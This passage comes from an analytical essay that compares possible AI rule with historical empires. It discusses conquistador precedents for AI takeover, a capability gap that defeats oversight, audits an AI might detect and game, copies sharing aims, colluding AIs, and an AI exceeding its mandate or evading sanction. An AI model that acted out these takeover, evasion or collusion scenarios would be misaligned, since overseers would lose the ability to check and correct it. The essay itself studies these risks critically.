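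Accepting a way of settling old claims did not commit Māori to accepting everything the government did. In 2024 a small governing party, ACT, proposed a law to redefine the treaty's principles. The Tribunal found that the policy breached them, but the government introduced the bill anyway. Tens of thousands of people marched to parliament in November, and in April 2025 parliament rejected the bill by 112 votes to 11. The other governing parties had already said they would not pass it, so it is hard to know how much the Tribunal or the marchers contributed to its defeat.

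### Public acceptance of decisions by AI

Nobody has yet lived under an AI ruler, so researchers mostly ask people about imagined or limited uses. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked 1,103 people in 69 countries a question close to Estlund's. Asked to assume that AI decided more accurately than humans, 70.6% still said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

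The same survey suggests that some of this is a dislike of having anyone else decide. Only 3.7% of respondents most wanted an AI to make community decisions on their behalf, and only 8.4% most wanted another person to. Nearly half preferred an AI that helped them understand the issues while they decided. The respondents were mostly under 35, urban and comfortable online, so they don't represent the world's population and may well be friendlier to AI than other people.

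People object less when the work is routine. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, surveyed 987 people in Britain and 2,157 in Japan in November 2024. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support for AI doing simple administrative tasks was 2.72 in Britain and 3.08 in Japan, compared with 2.23 and 2.75 for complex tasks. Pickering and colleagues describe people in both countries as relatively open to routine uses, though three of the four averages are below the midpoint of 3.

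The survey also found that people who trusted the government were more willing to let it use AI, but belief in AI's benefits was more closely linked to support. British respondents rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that AI has many beneficial applications, and each extra point of agreement went with 0.36 points more support for its use in simple tasks. The survey cannot show which came first, since people who already liked the idea of AI in government may have been more inclined to see benefits.

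Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) separated the two in an experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*. They had 1,198 people in Britain read short descriptions of how officials handle taxes, welfare benefits and bail. In some versions people did the work, and in others an AI did the routine parts and improved the service. Reading about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, about a third of a standard deviation. But the same readers also felt more strongly that they were losing control over government decisions, which is Pettit's worry, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, or a quarter of a standard deviation.

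Other readers learned of the benefits and one of three drawbacks: the government was coming to depend on the AI, people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or its workings were hard to see. In each of these groups, the sense of losing control averaged about 5.4, compared with 4.14 among those who read about human officials. Trust was also lower than among those who read about human officials, and between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted the state to use less AI.

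People who have just read a warning will be more worried, and the survey took only about six and a half minutes and asked about imaginary cases. But the warnings were realistic, and all three would apply to the budget AI. Wuttke and colleagues expect what they call "failure by success", in which early benefits lead a government to use AI more widely until people notice the dependence and turn against it.

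People seem to accept AI more readily when humans make the final decision. A review, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), describes a German experiment from 2020 in which people consistently regarded fully autonomous decisions by AI as illegitimate, but objected less when AI supported human decision-makers. In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) tested a more realistic case in a survey of 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022. Some read that an AI would propose sites for wind turbines, using data that included residents' attitudes, while others read that a citizens' council would propose them. Officials made the final decision in both versions.

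Respondents rated the citizens' council slightly higher on whether people like them could influence the decision. Their ratings of the fairness of the process and the quality of its results showed no detectable difference. The council's small advantage is surprising, since real citizens would have sat on it and argued. The finding could mean that people will accept an AI as long as an official signs off on its proposals. That would be reassuring if the official really checked them, but the members of parliament who pass the AI's budget unamended are also signing off.

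The evidence is weak that people will accept AI rule once they are used to it, as some technologists expect. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared two waves of a survey and found that people had become less willing to let AI make decisions. In an experiment, Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv hired more than 1,500 American workers online and had either a human manager or an algorithm assign their tasks. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public on use* (2026), having an algorithm as a boss had little effect on the workers' views about AI in government, whereas factual information about AI changed those views significantly. The job was short and only a couple of dollars were at stake, so years of dealing with an AI tax office might have more effect.

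If information changes people's minds, it matters who supplies it. When an AI's individual decisions are too complex to explain, Abiri recommends that its operators publish stable principles for what it will and won't do, send a short letter giving reasons when a decision has serious consequences, and guarantee an impartial review. The letters would help people see when a decision was justified, but a slanted letter could make an unjustified decision look justified too. The review would protect people better, provided the reviewer did not rely on the same AI.

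Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied how people respond to decisions they did not want. An AI interviewer first collected people's experiences of a policy question. In an experiment with 181 participants, some then explored a display that showed these experiences beside the predicted support for each policy. All the participants faced such decisions, but those who used the display trusted the process more, saw it as more legitimate and better understood people who disagreed with them.

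If parliament offered such a display to the midwife's town, she might hear from a farmer whose life the new ambulances had saved, and feel less bitter about losing her ward. That would be worth something if closing the ward was right. But the farmer's story could be just as true and moving if the forecast behind the closure was biased, and she would then have less reason to look for the error.

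## How far evidence about human empires applies to AI

Every ruler in the historical record was human, and an AI would differ from them in ways that could lead us to overstate or understate the danger. LawAI's *AI is Like…* surveys 55 analogies for AI and describes cases where the choice of analogy influenced internet and AI law, so a poor comparison can do practical harm. Two of the more detailed comparisons with empires begin with how stronger powers took control.

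### Conquests as precedents

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) used historical conquests to argue that an AI could take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and two years later he held Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa and Malacca for Portugal in 1510 and 1511. The conquerors had somewhat better weapons, but their opponents hugely outnumbered them. Kokotajlo inferred that a small AI could take over in mildly favourable circumstances, but warned that he was no historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

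In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, Kokotajlo described conquest as mostly diplomacy. A conqueror persuades some people to obey him and wins a battle with their help, which gains him allies for the next one. The Spaniards also had more practice dealing with unfamiliar peoples. Pizarro, unlike the Incas, knew what Cortés had done in Mexico.

Readers objected that smallpox was the main reason the conquistadors won. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew this after reading three histories. The timing partly supports each side. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in late 1520, a year after Cortés had entered the city and captured its ruler, and it killed his allies too. But the Aztecs had driven him out in the summer of 1520, and the epidemic killed their new ruler before Cortés returned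 to besiege them. Disease can't explain Afonso's victories, because people around the Indian Ocean had the same immunity as the Portuguese.

Local allies are a bigger complication. Cortés won only with the help of thousands of them, as a Times Higher Education review of the political scientist Jason Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* notes. Sharman's *Myths of military revolution* argues that before the Industrial Revolution Europeans expanded mainly by winning local support, and especially by deferring to powerful states they could not beat. Kokotajlo's account already includes allies such as the Tlaxcalans, who hated Tenochtitlan and used Cortés against it. The equivalent for AI would be a political faction that beats its rivals with the help of AI advisers and then finds that the advisers are running the country.

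Kokotajlo also chose his cases because the conquerors won. When someone at the talk asked about failures, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, for example, landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men, four of whom reached Mexico. Portugal and the Habsburgs put huge numbers of men and large sums of money into North Africa and gained little, according to the Asian Review of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak*. Choosing only successes does little to weaken the claim that a small force can sometimes conquer a large one, but it makes the cases a poor guide to how likely that is. Still, Spain could survive many failed expeditions, and one Spanish victory was enough to end the Aztec empire.

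*Precedents for the Unprecedented* (Miller, 2026) gives historical examples for each of thirteen ways that a superintelligence could go wrong. Some of these examples are closer to open management than Cortés's campaign was. Rome's emperors hired the Praetorian Guard to protect them, and the guards later murdered one emperor and auctioned the throne. The East India Company began as a trading firm and ended up collecting taxes. Miller concludes that the losers in such cases let a more capable force inside their defences, gave it important powers and trusted written rules to restrain it.

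A reader replied that Miller should have included cases in which the defences held, since most governments are not controlled by their own guards. Siam and Ethiopia would be two such cases. Without them, nobody can estimate how often letting in a stronger party ends badly. Another reader traced one of Miller's examples, a Soviet factory that met its target by making a few enormous nails, to a 1954 magazine cartoon. The mistake doesn't affect Miller's other examples, but it shows how easily a story can be included because it fits the argument.

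Many arguments about AI assume a ruler more intelligent than its subjects, but none of these conquerors was more intelligent than the people he defeated. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records one such argument, in which an AI that surpasses people can predict and exploit them, and they therefore cannot control it, negotiate with it or contest what it does. Conquest offers little evidence for that last step, but political theory might offer some.

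### Rost's argument from comparable minds

Rost starts with what theories of government require of the governed. The philosopher John Rawls wanted citizens to be able to follow and accept the reasons for basic political decisions. Pettit's theory requires citizens to recognise arbitrary interference, and Raz's requires them to judge an authority's record. Rost argues that people can do these things only if rulers and ruled think in roughly comparable ways. Theorists never had to state this assumption, because it has been true of every ruler so far.

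People can judge their rulers without matching their expertise, as legislators do when they oversee a central bank. Rost divides accountability into openness, answerability (having to justify decisions to a body that can question them) and sanction. A central bank may reveal little of its reasoning, but it can still have to answer a committee's questions, and politicians can replace its governor. As long as the gap in expertise stays this limited, one of these checks can be weak without weakening the others.

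With a radical gap, Rost argues, the checks fail together. Overseers who cannot judge the ruler's work would not know what to make of its documents or its answers, or when to punish it. Suppose each of three checks misses an abuse 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it with a probability of

$$0.1^3 = 0.001$$

or once in a thousand cases. If all three depend on a single ability that is missing 10% of the time, they all miss it once in ten.

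Rost applies this to an imagined AI with a limited job, such as checking whether countries are keeping a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or replace the AI and must regularly renew its mandate, and it is at least trying to do its job. After trying each of six requirements on an existing institution, Rost asks whether the AI would meet them.

| Requirement | Existing institution | Rost's verdict on the AI |
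|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: a defensible right to rule | Sentencing software | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Fails for now; technical progress could help |
| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Fails for now; technical progress could help |
| Non-domination: people can contest what it does | European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
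| Subsidiarity: it does only what lower levels cannot | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience: its failure would not bring down everything else | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would occur however people built the AI. Rost argues that the AI would fail on legitimacy because citizens could not follow its reasons, and on non-domination because its power to interfere would come from its superior ability, which no reform of the oversight bodies would reduce.

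Subsidiarity would fail because the AI's job would keep growing. Legislatures would give it more tasks because it did them well. In a crisis it might exceed its mandate, and people would approve afterwards because its actions had worked. The boundaries between policy areas are also vague. Limits of this kind are already weak. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected that a proposed EU regulation on collective action, such as strikes, overstepped the EU's role. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments.

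The arrangement would lack resilience because so much would depend on one system. Rost considers a single AI, and he accepts that several AIs checking one another might solve this problem and reduce the problem of domination.

He expects critics to say that an AI was bound to fail requirements taken from democratic theory, and replies that existing institutions get mixed results on them. His definition of a radical gap is harder to defend. He calls a gap radical when overseers can no longer judge the ruler well enough for the usual checks to work, so the checks fail almost by definition. The argument also cannot show whether any particular AI would create such a gap.

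Sanction also depends less on judgement than the argument implies, since OpenAI could halt a research model that nobody there understood. Rost considers sanction the most tractable part of accountability, provided the AI can't evade it.

### Whether more capable means incomprehensible

Rost holds that people would normally be unable to understand a ruler far more capable than they are. This view can be tested in mathematics, where AI has recently solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations.

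On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude's help. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes the proof as around 17 million lines of Lean code. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library confirmed the proof within a day, but no human has read it through. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

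That looks like good evidence for Rost, but the proof is hard to understand partly because of how Alpöge released it. He first said that a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this a joke. The real figure was 60,000 pages, he had made no effort to keep the proof short, and he suspected that most of it was unnecessary.

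The proof's ideas may also be less alien than its length suggests. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching much further ahead than a person could. Zador is not a mathematician and relied on automated analysis. If he is right, though, a mathematician could follow any one step, and the obstacle is the number of steps.

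People have found other AI proofs easier to understand. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that experts called OpenAI's solution to an 80-year-old geometry problem "clever" and "elegant". Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes a case in between. Henry Yuen, an expert in the field, read an AI's proof but could not say what wider theory it belonged to or what else its methods might prove. He spent about an hour asking ChatGPT and found the answers frustrating. Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain", so that you could work out the result again from the idea. By that standard, Yuen did not yet understand the proof.

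Greater ability doesn't always make an AI's reasoning incomprehensible, and people can often confirm a result before they understand it. Confirmation without understanding might satisfy Raz, who asks only that people can judge an authority's record, but it would not satisfy Rawls. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight as well as certainty. The midwife could make the same objection to a budget that was certified but not explained.

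Tao wants mathematicians to work harder on "proof digestion", which includes explaining a proof and replacing the first version with a better one. They can spend years on this, but the midwife's ward may close in the spring. A later AI might also use ideas that no person can grasp.

### What would be worse than under an empire

Subjects of empires often took decades to learn how their rulers worked. Samoa became independent 41 years after its chiefs petitioned George V for self-government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the possibility of AI compressing a century of progress into a decade. If that happened, people would not learn ten times faster, and by the time they found a reliable way to check one system, a system two generations newer might be in charge.

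An AI could also copy itself. Britain relied on the emirs of Northern Nigeria partly because it had few officials, but an AI could put a capable administrator in every village. The copies might all have the same aims. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of one to three leading AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything.

Human rulers needed food, porters and soldiers from the people around them. The Tlaxcalans got better treatment than other peoples after the conquest because they had been useful. In the same interview, Kokotajlo said that whoever controls all the AIs will not need humans. An AI that was still gaining power might need human allies, as Cortés did, so people would have the most bargaining power early on.

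Colonised peoples often regained their independence because they learned their rulers' methods and the rulers exhausted themselves fighting one another. Conquest also left gaps in control. According to Asian Review of Books, Europeans took decades or even centuries after their first victories to gain actual control of the Americas. An AI that already ran the ministries would have that control from the start and could keep improving faster than people learned. People might still regain their independence if AI progress levelled off or if they used other AIs to catch up, but the history of decolonisation gives little reason to expect it.

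### What would be better

Unlike colonised peoples, who did not create their rulers, AI developers choose what to reward in training and can shape an AI's goals before anyone gives it power. Miller describes an Ottoman attempt to do something similar with people. The sultans took boys from Christian families, converted them, raised them in barracks and made them into an infantry corps, the Janissaries, loyal only to the court. This worked for generations. But the soldiers acquired wealth and interests of their own in Istanbul, killed a sultan who wanted reform and blocked later changes until another sultan destroyed the corps in 1826. Developers control far more of an AI's training than the sultans did of a boy's upbringing, but the AI's goals may still change once it has a position to defend.

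They can also examine its internal activity, although the tools remain unreliable, and run it repeatedly on the same case. An auditor could give the budget AI identical accounts and change only which party had won the midwife's district. If the ward closed more often under one party than the other, the auditor would have found favouritism. Suppose the AI's decisions vary from run to run and it closes the ward about half the time. With $n$ runs of each version, chance alone would produce a difference in closure rates of typically about

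$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

which is two percentage points for 1,250 runs. A difference of four points would therefore be fairly good evidence of bias. Nobody could run Warren Hastings's government of Bengal again with one fact changed. The method is less useful if the AI recognises the exercise and behaves better during it.

Developers might also make an AI honest by design. The United States broke treaties with the Kiowa and the Cherokee that an AI unable to break its word would have kept. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo suggests that the United States and China, which don't trust each other's promises, might trust suitably trained AIs to enforce an agreement. But each country would need proof that the other had not trained the AI in its own favour, and even an honest AI might not share people's goals.

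### How the differences affect each kind of check

| Check | Likely effect of AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a ruler's account with what lies behind it | Stronger | People can examine a model's internal activity |
| Hiring an adviser | Mixed | People can test an AI adviser thoroughly, but it may share the ruler's errors |
| Using the ruler's own records | Weaker | One AI could keep every set of accounts |
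| Verifying claims mathematically | Stronger | An AI can write proofs that a simple program checks |
| Appealing to courts and the public | Weaker | Copies have no rivalries for people to exploit |
| Outside inspection | Stronger, if the AI cannot recognise tests | Inspectors can rerun decisions with one fact changed |
| Being needed | Weaker | An AI may be able to replace the workers |
| Refusing or leaving | Weaker over time | People may lose the skills to manage without it |

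The case of advisers is the hardest to judge. Miller wrote his essay with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini and found their errors "surprisingly uncorrelated". That is one user's impression, but it is encouraging for anyone who wants a second opinion from another company's model. Kokotajlo imagines AIs from different companies reading one another's internal activity, which Siam's foreign advisers could not do. But if the AIs colluded, people would have no independent way to find out.

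The checks that AI could strengthen mostly require access to the model, expensive equipment or specialist staff, while ordinary people could use several of the checks it would weaken. For example, the women of Oloko did not need permission to surround a warrant chief's house, but the midwife could rerun the budget AI only if whoever controlled it let her.
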